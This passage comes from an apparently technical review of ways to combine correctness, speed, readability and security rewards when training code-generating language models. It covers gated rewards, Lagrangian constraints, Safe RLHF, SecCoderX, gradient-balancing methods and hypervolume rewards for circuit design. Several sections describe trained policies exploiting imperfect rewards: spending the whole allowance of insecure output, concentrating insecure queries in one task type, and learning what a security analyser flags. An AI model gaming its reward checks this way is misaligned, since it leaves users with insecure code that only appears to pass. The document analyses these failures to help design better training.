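| Multitask, ten bands | 39.8 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 41.2 | 20.5 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the model was trained on the same enlarged set of tests with no speed reward beyond a ten-second limit, 46.9% of its programs were correct and 20.6% were both correct and in the faster half. The combined reward kept almost all of that correctness and produced many more fast programs. The additive reward lost 11 percentage points of correctness. A slightly larger share of its correct programs were in the faster half (71%, compared with 68% for the combined reward), but it produced far fewer correct programs. With speed as the only reward, the model stopped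 solving problems.

The difference between adding and gating is much larger than chance would explain. Chambon and colleagues estimate from repeated runs that two single runs of this model must differ by about 2 points to be told apart. Under ranking, the pass/fail versions of the combined and two-gate rewards differ by less than that.

Finer speed scores didn't help. Chambon and colleagues suggest this is because scoring speed in bands filters out some timing noise that a continuous score passes on to the model. They also tried to protect correctness by giving every correct program at least a third or a half of the top reward. Correctness didn't rise, and the share of correct programs in the faster half fell from 24.3% to 21.9% and 21.4%, respectively.

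### Larger models

Results for two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Meta's CWM, add some qualifications. The two-gate rows use ten speed bands and differ only in whether the speed score is the program's average percentile or its rank among all solutions by that average. Each cell gives the percentage correct, then the percentage both correct and in the faster half.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
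|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 54.8 / 21.1 | 69.8 / 30.7 |
| Enlarged tests, no speed reward | 60.0 / 28.7 | 71.5 / 35.6 |
| Combined, pass/fail | 55.7 / 39.6 | 70.2 / 50.4 |
| Two-gate, average percentile | 59.6 / 36.3 | 70.1 / 46.6 |
| Two-gate, place in the ranking | 59.3 / 37.6 | 71.2 / 49.0 |
| Additive, pass/fail | – | 68.3 / 49.9 |

On Qwen, correctness was 55.7% with the combined reward, down from 60.0% for the fairer baseline, which used better tests. The combined reward looks harmless only when compared with training on the original tests, the comparison that Chambon and colleagues emphasise. It treats a correct but slow program as a failure, so training doesn't encourage the model to fall back on a slow solution when it can't find a fast one. The two-gate rewards give some credit for slow but correct programs, and they reduced correctness by less than a percentage point.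 The same pattern appeared on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems. Qwen solved 52.7% of them after training on the original tests, 49.1% with the combined reward and about 52.4% with either two-gate reward.

On CWM, the additive reward did almost as well as the gated rewards, probably because CWM already solves 70% of the problems and so writes fewer fast but wrong programs for the reward to reinforce. Gating therefore seems to matter most when the model often fails the required check. The choice between the combined and the two-gate reward depends on the attribute. A slow, correct program is still useful and should earn some reward, but a query that passes the tests and is vulnerable to injection probably should not.

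### Constraining the average

For a constraint, let $J_q$ be the policy's average score for speed and readability, and $J_s$ the share of its programs that are secure. With a required share of $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\theta \; J_q(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_s(\theta) \ge d.$$

The usual method moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which gives the Lagrangian:

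$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_q(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_s(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the policy to raise $L$, which amounts to using a weighted reward in which security has weight $\lambda$. The second measures the policy's security and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - J_s)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the policy falls short of the target and falls once the policy exceeds it. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the same additive update to train a model that detects invented claims.

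Suppose the target is 0.95, the measured security is 0.80 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplier rises by $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. On the example programs, with speed and readability weighted equally, A and C earn $0.625 + \lambda$ and E earns 0.8, so A overtakes E once the multiplier exceeds 0.175. If security stays at 0.80 for three updates and then jumps to 1, the multiplier changes like this:

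| Update | Measured security | Multiplier afterwards | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.075 | E |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.150 | E |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.225 | A and C |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.200 | A and C |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.175 | A, C and E |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.150 | E |

After the sixth update, training favours the insecure program again because the best policy under the constraint uses the whole allowance. Writing A or C 95% of the time and E 5% of the time gives an average quality of 0.634, compared with 0.625 for never writing E. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which penalises agents for overspending, shows more generally that if the multiplier settles at a positive value below any cap, the violation rate equals the permitted rate. A trainer who sets a target of 95% should therefore expect about 5% of programs to be insecure.

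An average can also hide failures that are concentrated in one kind of task. If 5% of the prompts involve database queries, a policy could write an injectable query for every one of them and still reach 95%. A separate constraint for each kind of task, with its own multiplier, prevents this. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) goes further in supervised fine-tuning by giving every training example its own multiplier. This is closer to a gate, because a good result on one example can't offset a failure on another.

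To work with Lagrange multipliers, GRPO needs to drop its division by each group's standard deviation. The division changes how much each prompt counts, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the Lagrangian. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* therefore leaves the division out of its derivation.

### Safe RLHF

Researchers first applied the method to language models to make chat safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. Separate questions also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, compared with 62%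 when a single question covered both.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to be safe, which would have worked like a gate. They replaced this requirement with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response. A limit on the average is weaker than a limit on the share of harmful responses, since a very safe response can offset a harmful one. In two of the three training rounds, the average cost had to be at most −3. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one harmful response with a cost of +10 average −3.5, which meets that limit. For code, scoring each program as either secure or insecure avoids this problem.

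Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round the researchers also attacked the model to find new harmful prompts and added them to the training data.

A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF. In theory, a multiplier that has settled is equivalent to a fixed weight, so a finer search might have found a weight that matched Safe RLHF. A constraint is more practical because the trainer can set a target in meaningful units and let training search for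 the weight.

Meeting the target during training doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF lacks this guarantee, and also requires the model to be safe with high probability. The gap matters with small samples, because if 95 of 100 programs are secure, the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the true rate could easily be 92%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including a version of DPO with a safety constraint and a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

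Almost none of this work concerns code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) discusses constrained optimisation as a way to make generated code safer, but the code-specific system it describes, S-GRPO, combines rewards for compilation, security and format. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns diffusion models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Training an ordinary code model with a security constraint and an adjustable multiplier appears largely untried, so the case for it rests on chat experiments and theory.

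### SecCoderX: rewarding security only in usable code

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) use something between a gate and a weighted sum in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. Their system, SecCoderX, starts from collections of real vulnerable code. A language model works out what kinds of software each snippet might belong to, then writes programming tasks likely to lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 prompts covering 24 types of weakness and five programming languages.

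A separate 8-billion-parameter model checks security. It receives the program and the type of weakness the prompt was designed to provoke, reasons about the code and gives a verdict. Because it reads the code without running or compiling it, it can assess fragments that some static analysers can't process.

Wu and colleagues had no unit tests for these prompts. As a substitute, they compare each new program with the one that the model wrote before training. The reward is

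$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{sec}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{sec}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{tree}}).$$

The format term is 1 for a properly marked code block. The security term is 2 if the check finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The last score, $r_{\text{tree}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, ignoring names.

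| Program | Format | Security | Length | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, tree similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter, tree similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| Secure but empty, tree similarity 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |

The product in the last term gives a large bonus only to programs that are secure and close to the original length. It also gives empty code, which is trivially secure, a lower reward than insecure code. This avoids the failure that Yao and colleagues saw in REAL when they rewarded only a clean analysis. But as the third row shows, a secure program that is 40% shorter than the original earns less than an insecure one of the usual length, even if it works perfectly. When the length term is negative, the formula also penalises a program more for being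 similar to the original, which is probably unintended.

To score the results, Wu and colleagues use the Effective Safety Rate, which counts security only to the extent that the program works:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, s_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the program's function score from 0 to 1, and $s_i$ is 1 if it is secure and 0 if not. A secure program that passes half its tests adds 0.5, and an insecure program adds nothing. The measure therefore has a gate for security but gives partial credit for function.

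The table compares SecCoderX with the earlier methods ProSec, which trains on preference pairs, and SafeCoder, which uses supervised fine-tuning. Each cell gives the security rate, function score and Effective Safety Rate as percentages averaged over two benchmarks.

| Model | Original | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0 / 39.4 / 20.0 | 46.5 / 20.7 / 11.6 | 50.0 / 30.9 / 17.2 | 49.0 / 41.8 / 21.9 |
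| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6 / 52.4 / 28.4 | 43.1 / 23.5 / 13.1 | 44.4 / 37.7 / 19.5 | 55.4 / 51.0 / 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 / 57.3 / 32.5 | 48.3 / 37.2 / 20.5 | 43.7 / 40.4 / 20.2 | 54.0 / 56.3 / 35.8 |

SecCoderX raised the Effective Safety Rate for all three models, while both earlier methods lowered it. Wu and colleagues describe the gain as about 10%, but that is relative to the starting rate. The absolute gain is 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and nearly half of the programs are still insecure.

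The evidence that SecCoderX preserves function is also mixed. On one benchmark, a language model judged whether the code worked. The other, CWEval, uses unit tests, and its function score fell from 60.2% to 56.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 59.1% to 56.5% for the smaller one. But both models improved slightly at solving general programming problems on the first attempt.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the security term lowered the Effective Safety Rate, their main measure, by 2.6 points, and removing the length term lowered it by 2.3. Removing the tree similarity score raised it by 0.5, with function down 5.6 points and security up 2.0. Rewarding tree similarity could also hinder speed, as the similarity reward in *CorrGRPO* can. None of the benchmarks measured speed or readability.

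### When too few programs pass

A gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every program fails. On a hard problem where 5% of programs pass the tests, 44% of groups of 16 contain no passing program. If the gate also requires speed and security, and only 24% of the programs that pass the tests are fast and secure enough, 82% of groups contain no program that passes the gate.

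Chambon and colleagues found that 40% to 50% of groups could have identical rewards when Qwen 2.5 7B began training with a pass/fail speed requirement. Over a whole run, the training system skipped about 25% of batches for this reason with the original tests, 28% with the enlarged tests and 32% with the combined reward. With CWM, the skipped share fell by about a tenth instead, because all the programs in a group often solved an easy problem and the speed requirement gave them different rewards.

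Sampling more programs per prompt makes it less likely that they all fail. In the 5% example, 64 programs reduce the chance from 44% to about 4%. A trainer can also give partial credit, as *SecureCodeRL* does for programs that only run. This credit must stay below the reward for any program that passes the gate. A two-gate reward follows this rule because it scores correct programs above wrong ones even when none is fast enough.

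### Targets that the model can't reach

A set of thresholds can be impossible to meet together even when each one looks reasonable. Chambon and colleagues set a separate time limit for each test, based on how fast the better human solutions ran on it. Different solutions are fast on different inputs, so one program may not be able to meet every limit. They stopped these runs halfway because too many groups had equal rewards. At that point the models solved 31.0% to 35.5% of problems, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two other speed-trained models at the same stage. Limits based on the slowest time among the best 80% of human solutions worked much better, with 45.0% of problems solved after full training.

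If a constraint's target is impossible to meet, its multiplier rises without limit, so security eventually dominates the reward and speed and readability stop mattering. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* caps each multiplier, which limits this effect but means the model may miss the target. If the target is 100%, the measured rate can never exceed it, so the multiplier rises whenever an insecure program appears and never falls. A gate is usually better for a requirement that strict. For a looser one, the trainer can measure what the model achieves before training and raise the target in stages.

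### Multipliers that oscillate

Even with a reachable target, the multiplier can oscillate because it responds to the policy's past behaviour. In the worked example, it rose too far, then fell until E was attractive again. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* lists unstable oscillation and weak constraint enforcement as common faults of Lagrangian methods.

Smaller steps and averaged measurements reduce the swings. Dai and colleagues update the multiplier from a moving average of the cost and divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy's updates larger. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly normalises the weights on the reward and the constraints so that they add up to 1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, but someone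 has to choose its size.

The KL penalty also helps by smoothing the policy's response, as it does with fixed weights. If the reference model writes all five example programs equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy goes gradually from 31% secure at a multiplier of 0 to 95% secure at about 0.38, with no sudden switch at 0.175. A trainer should still choose the final model by its measured security, since the last update may fall at a low point in the cycle.

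### Errors in the required check

If a security check wrongly fails a program, the program loses part of its reward under a weighted sum but all of it under a gate, so the check's accuracy matters more with a gate. Tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. For one contest problem, Chambon and colleagues found that 33% of solutions known to be incorrect passed the original tests. For another, newly generated tests rejected 52% of correct solutions because an input broke the problem's rules. The researchers discarded problems where the new tests rejected more than a quarter of correct solutions.

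Security checks are less reliable still. Across four benchmarks, the reward model in SecCoderX found 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. If half of the programs tested were vulnerable, these figures imply that a gate using this model on similar code would pass about 44% of safe programs and 19% of vulnerable ones. That still favours secure code on average, but many individual verdicts would be wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many samples, but consistent ones train the model in the wrong behaviour, such as avoiding a safe library call that the gate always rejects.

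False alarms can also make a constraint impossible to satisfy. Take the analyser from the earlier example, which flags 90% of unsafe programs and 10% of safe ones. If a share $u$ of programs is unsafe, the measured security is

$$1 - 0.9u - 0.1(1-u) = 0.9 - 0.8u.$$

A policy that never writes an unsafe program has a measured security rate of 0.90, so the multiplier would keep rising forever if the target were 0.95. To require that 95% of programs really are secure, the trainer should set the measured target at 0.86. Both of the analyser's error rates can change as the model learns what the analyser flags, so experts need to recheck a sample of programs during training and adjust the target.

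## Using Pareto methods to find compromises

Gates and constraints protect correctness and security, but the trainer still has to balance speed against readability. Researchers use "Pareto method" for two different ways of doing this. Some methods change each training update so that improving one attribute doesn't worsen another. Others look for a set of programs or models that covers the Pareto front, so that someone can choose from it.

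### Updates that improve every attribute

A loss's gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training lowers the loss by moving the model's parameters in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ for the speed loss and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ for the readability loss. If training takes a small step against a vector $d$, loss $i$ falls by about $g_i \cdot d$ per unit of step size.

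With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on readability, the combined gradient is

$$0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.68,\; 0.16).$$

The step's dot product is 0.68 with $g_1$ and −0.28 with $g_2$, so the step improves speed but makes readability worse. Equal weights give the step $(0.2, 0.4)$, whose dot product with each gradient is 0.2, so both losses fall. Any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625 improves both.

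The vector $(0.2, 0.4)$ is the shortest that any weighted average of the two gradients can produce. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) brought to deep networks, looks for this shortest vector at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of each attribute's loss.
2. Find the weights $c_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, that make $\|\sum_i c_i g_i\|$ as small as possible.
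3. If the smallest length is zero, stop.
4. Otherwise, take a step against the combined gradient and repeat.

For two gradients, the weight on the first is

$$c_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example this is 1.6/3.2, or 0.5.

The shortest combination $d$ improves every loss because $g_i \cdot d$ is never less than $\|d\|^2$. If it were less for some gradient, shifting a little weight to that gradient would make $d$ shorter. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives an equivalent description, in which MGDA picks the direction that maximises the smallest improvement across the losses, with a penalty on step length.

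MGDA is sensitive to the lengths of the gradients. When training has almost finished with one attribute, its gradient is tiny, so MGDA gives it nearly all the weight and the combined gradient becomes very short. The other attributes then hardly improve. MGDA also doesn't let the trainer prioritise some attributes over others.

### CAGrad and the clipped version in RACO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced a method called CAGrad that starts from the average gradient and limits how far the correction can go. Chen and colleagues adapted it to DPO in their method, RACO, and replaced the average with the user's weights $w_i$. Each update works like this:

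1. Compute the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Consider only updates within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.
3. Among these, choose the update that does most for the loss that gains least.

The solution is

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i,$$

where the correction weights $p_i$ minimise $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. The search therefore involves one number per attribute instead of one per model parameter. With $c = 0$ the method is ordinary weighted training, and as $c$ becomes very large its direction approaches MGDA's.

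Chen and colleagues found that the correction could favour the attribute the user cares less about. RACO therefore replaces each $p_i$ with the smaller of $p_i$ and $w_i$ before computing the correction's direction. For the two gradients above, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the methods give these updates:

| Method | Update $d$ | Fall in speed loss | Fall in readability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.68, 0.16) | 0.68 | −0.28 |
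| MGDA | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | (0.51, 0.38) | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.9$ | (0.35, 0.69) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Clipped CAGrad, $c = 0.9$ | (0.57, 0.78) | 0.57 | 0.28 |

At $c = 0.4$, the correction is just large enough to stop readability from getting worse, so CAGrad doesn't guarantee that every loss falls. Clipping has no effect here because the whole correction points along the readability gradient, so shrinking its weight doesn't change its direction. At $c = 0.9$, the correction weights are about 0.09 and 0.91, and both losses fall equally despite the user's preference for speed. Clipping lowers the larger weight to 0.2, which restores much of the emphasis on speed.

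Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO's training converges, it does so at a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary weighted training aims for the same kind of point. A neural network's loss has many such points, so RACO may reach a better one, or it may take a better route to one. But the theorem gives no reason to expect compromises that the weighted loss doesn't favour. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

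### RACO's results on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summarisation and chat safety, not on code. For one summarisation task, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair had a quality label, which showed the summary people had judged better, and a conciseness label, which always favoured the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed in 60% of pairs. They compared RACO with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, which also needs no reward model, using five sets of objective weights.

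RACO had the best trade-offs on both models, measured by how strongly each model favoured the winning summaries in 2,000 held-out pairs. With Llama and a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also improved conciseness.

However, this measure can't show progress on pairs with opposing labels. If a model favours the better, longer summary with probability 0.7, that pair scores 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for conciseness, and these scores always add up to 1. When both averages rise, the net gain must come from pairs where the better summary was also shorter. A second experiment avoids this problem by scoring newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness to the post. RACO did better there too, especially when the weights were very unequal.

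For safety, the researchers trained four Qwen and Gemma models of about 4 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those from the other two methods, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons with equal weights, and between 53% and 77% with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. With most of the weight on harmlessness, it lost three of the four match-ups on two of the models.

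The published win rates all correspond to 166 comparisons, so a rate between about 42% and 58% could easily be due to chance. Half of the 16 match-ups at the first two settings fall in that range, and RACO clearly won the other half. The researchers also chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so a trainer should expect to do some tuning.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, try to correct MGDA's sensitivity to gradient length. They divide each gradient by its loss when finding the weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients:

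$$c = \arg\min_{c}\Big\|\sum_i c_i \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|, \qquad d = \sum_i c_i g_i.$$

The method gives more weight to an attribute with a high loss and a small gradient, because that attribute is probably still far from its best point. On a toy problem where both losses had the same best point, the method reached that point in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled because one loss's gradient had almost vanished.

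Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the result as a shared descent direction, but the two steps use different gradients, so the update isn't guaranteed to reduce both losses. In the two-parameter example, a speed loss of 0.6 and a readability loss of 0.2 give weights of about 0.79 and 0.21, and the readability loss rises by 0.27 per unit of step size. That increase may be reasonable when readability is already good.

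The experiments used UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with separate scores for following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the best stored ones. MGDA-Decoupled improved the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points for Gemma-2-2B and 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B. It beat equal weights on every attribute for both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The four attributes overlap and all the data came from the same responses, so the experiment included few strong conflicts.

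### Gradient methods in reinforcement learning

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tests nine ways of combining rewards in reinforcement learning, including MGDA. On mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity, MGDA's accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B ended 42 percentage points below its peak, compared with 14 for a weighted sum. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, the weighted sum was the only method whose accuracy clearly fell while the other scores rose. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that the best method depends on the model.

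The paper also includes a small experiment on code. With a weighted sum of rewards for passing tests and for brevity, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, but its pass rate on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

The proposed remedy is a controller called COVER. An attribute tends to improve when the programs that score well on it also have high total rewards, so COVER raises an attribute's weight when this relationship becomes too weak. On MBPP, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0, but the brevity score was 0.72, compared with 0.86 for the weighted sum.

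### Why a Pareto-critical point may be a poor compromise

MGDA stops at a Pareto-critical point, where no small step improves every loss at once and some weighted average of the gradients is zero. The trade-off at such a point can still be poor. For example, if training has already made the code as fast as it can, the speed gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on speed then makes the weighted average zero, so MGDA stops no matter how unreadable the code is.

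Another policy may even dominate a Pareto-critical one. Suppose a policy always writes D, the slow, muddled program for the customer search. All the programs in a GRPO group are then identical, so the policy gets no gradient for any attribute. This makes it Pareto-critical, although always writing B or C would be better. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that these methods can generally guarantee only a Pareto-critical point for neural networks, because the losses aren't convex.

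The point MGDA reaches also depends on where it starts. Liu and colleagues ran it from several starting points on a toy problem, and it stopped at different places on the Pareto front. For code, two teams using the same procedure might get different models, one that mostly writes programs like A and another that mostly writes programs like C.

When the preference labels for A and C contradict each other, the gradients of the two losses always point in opposite directions, so no update improves both. Gradient methods help only when the attributes can be improved together to some extent.

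### Scoring programs by their largest shortfall

Finding a range of compromises requires a way to select programs like B, which a weighted sum never ranks first. Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scoring does this if the trainer applies it to each program instead of to averages. With $z_i$ as the ideal score on attribute $i$, a program's score is its largest weighted shortfall:

$$S(y) = \max_i \; w_i\,\big(z_i - r_i(y)\big).$$

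Lower is better. With an ideal score of 1 on every attribute and no difference in weights, the five programs get these results:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed shortfall | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Readability shortfall | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Security shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.70 | **0.45** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GRPO advantage | +0.11 | +1.54 | +0.11 | −0.17 | −1.60 |

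B's worst shortfall is the smallest, so training now encourages B far more than A or C. Without the security row, E would win with 0.40, so security still needs to be a gate or part of the score.

Different weights select different programs. If speed has weight $w$, readability has weight $1-w$ and safety is ignored, B wins when $w$ is between about 0.39 and 0.61, A wins above that range, and C below it. *GaussianPSL* (2025) cites the general result that each Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some set of weights, although nobody knows in advance which set.

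*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes a family of scores that connects the Chebyshev score to the weighted sum. Each shortfall is raised to a power $p$, and the score is the $p$-th root of their sum, so lower is better. At $p = 1$, which corresponds to the weighted sum, B scores 0.90 and loses to A and C, which score 0.75. At $p = 2$, the straight-line distance from the ideal point, B wins with 0.64 against 0.70. As $p$ grows, the score approaches the Chebyshev score.

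Counting only the largest shortfall gives no credit for improving anything else. A program that matched B's readability but had a speed of 0.90 would tie with B despite dominating it. A smoothed version gives the smaller shortfalls some influence too. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective policy learning, found smoothed scoring the most robust option on irregularly shaped fronts. It also had to estimate the ideal point from the scores seen so far because the best achievable scores were unknown, as they usually are for program speed.

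Choosing the training data carefully is another way to reach programs like B. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the examples closest to the Pareto front, draws a line from the best scores towards each desired trade-off, and fine-tunes a separate model on the examples nearest each line. For the secure search programs with equal priorities, B lies about 0.02 from the line, while A and C are more than 0.4 away. The paper's experiments covered chat and summarisation, where the method outperformed five earlier ones.

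### Hypervolume

A Chebyshev score measures one program, while hypervolume measures a whole set of programs. With two attributes, each program covers the rectangle between a reference point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover. With three attributes, the hypervolume is a volume.

Take speed and readability with a reference point of $(0, 0)$. A covers $0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.285$, C covers the same area, and they overlap by $0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.09$. Together they cover 0.48. B adds the part of its square that neither of them reaches:

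$$(0.55 - 0.30)^2 = 0.0625.$$

This brings the total to 0.5425. D adds nothing, because C dominates it. E would add 0.1625 if security didn't count. With security as a third axis and a reference value of 0, E's box has no thickness, so it adds nothing.

The credit each program gets depends on the order. If B comes first, it covers 0.3025, more than A or C alone, and each of them then adds 0.12. Moving the reference point to $(0.30, 0.30)$ would also change the credit, leaving A and C with no area.

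Researchers often use hypervolume only to compare finished sets. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) used an AI agent to improve the Python code that surrounds a language model. A weighted sum of accuracy, safety and token use guided the search. The resulting set had a hypervolume of 0.481, compared with 0.362 for the set from a search that considered only accuracy.

### Rewarding each circuit for what it adds

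*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) used hypervolume as the training reward. The models write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and the attributes are power use, delay and chip area. Each attribute's score is the reference circuit's value divided by the new circuit's, so a score above 1 means the new circuit is better than the reference on that attribute.

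Training repeats these steps:

1. Give the model a specification and the circuits found so far, with their power, delay and area.
2. Sample eight new circuits and test whether each does what the specification requires.
3. Give a failing circuit a reward of 0. Give a passing circuit 1 plus the hypervolume that it adds to the earlier ones, with a cap of 3 on the added part.
4. Update the model with GRPO.
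5. After a round of training, add the circuit with the largest contribution to the history and use the longer history as a new prompt.

The reward therefore has a correctness gate. A copy of an earlier circuit still gets 1 for passing but adds no volume, so the reward encourages the model to try a different trade-off.

The main comparison was with a reward that multiplies the three scores together. For the first circuit, the two rewards are the same apart from the cap, because the volume of a single box is the product of its sides. Other differences appear only once there are earlier circuits to take into account.

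Takeshita and colleagues tested two models on 45 problems, with ten circuits in each trial and 30 trials per problem. The table gives each method's hypervolume as a percentage of the hypervolume of the best circuits from all methods and trials together.

| Training reward | 3B model, 1 circuit | 3B model, 10 circuits | 7B model, 1 circuit | 7B model, 10 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 38.4 |
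| Combined score, no history | 10.4 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 37.8 |
| Tests only, with history | 15.5 | 19.2 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Combined score, with history | 17.2 | 21.6 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| Added hypervolume, with history | 22.9 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 |

After ten circuits, the new reward beat the combined score without history by 14.4 percentage points on the smaller model and 5.4 on the larger one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.5 to 27.0 points and 1.4 to 9.9 points. This comparison also changes several things besides the reward, since the model without history trained on 889 problems and the others on 78. The fourth row is a fairer baseline because only the reward differs, and the new reward beat it by 10.8 points on the smaller model and 11.2 on the larger one.

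The hypervolume reward also produced the most varied circuits. Models given a history and trained with either of the other rewards often wrote the same circuit throughout a trial, because a copy of a good circuit earned the full reward again. A penalty for repetition reduced the copying, but those models still did worse than the one trained with the hypervolume reward, which favoured only useful differences.

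When the researchers pooled all 30 trials, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model covered about as much of the Pareto front as the trained one. So the training seems to help a model find a good set in fewer attempts, but it may not extend what the model can find.

Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they used one benchmark, three attributes and little training data. They chose the 78 training problems because smaller circuits tended to be slower on them. Prompt length also limits how many earlier circuits the model can take as input, and nobody has shown that the method works outside circuit design.

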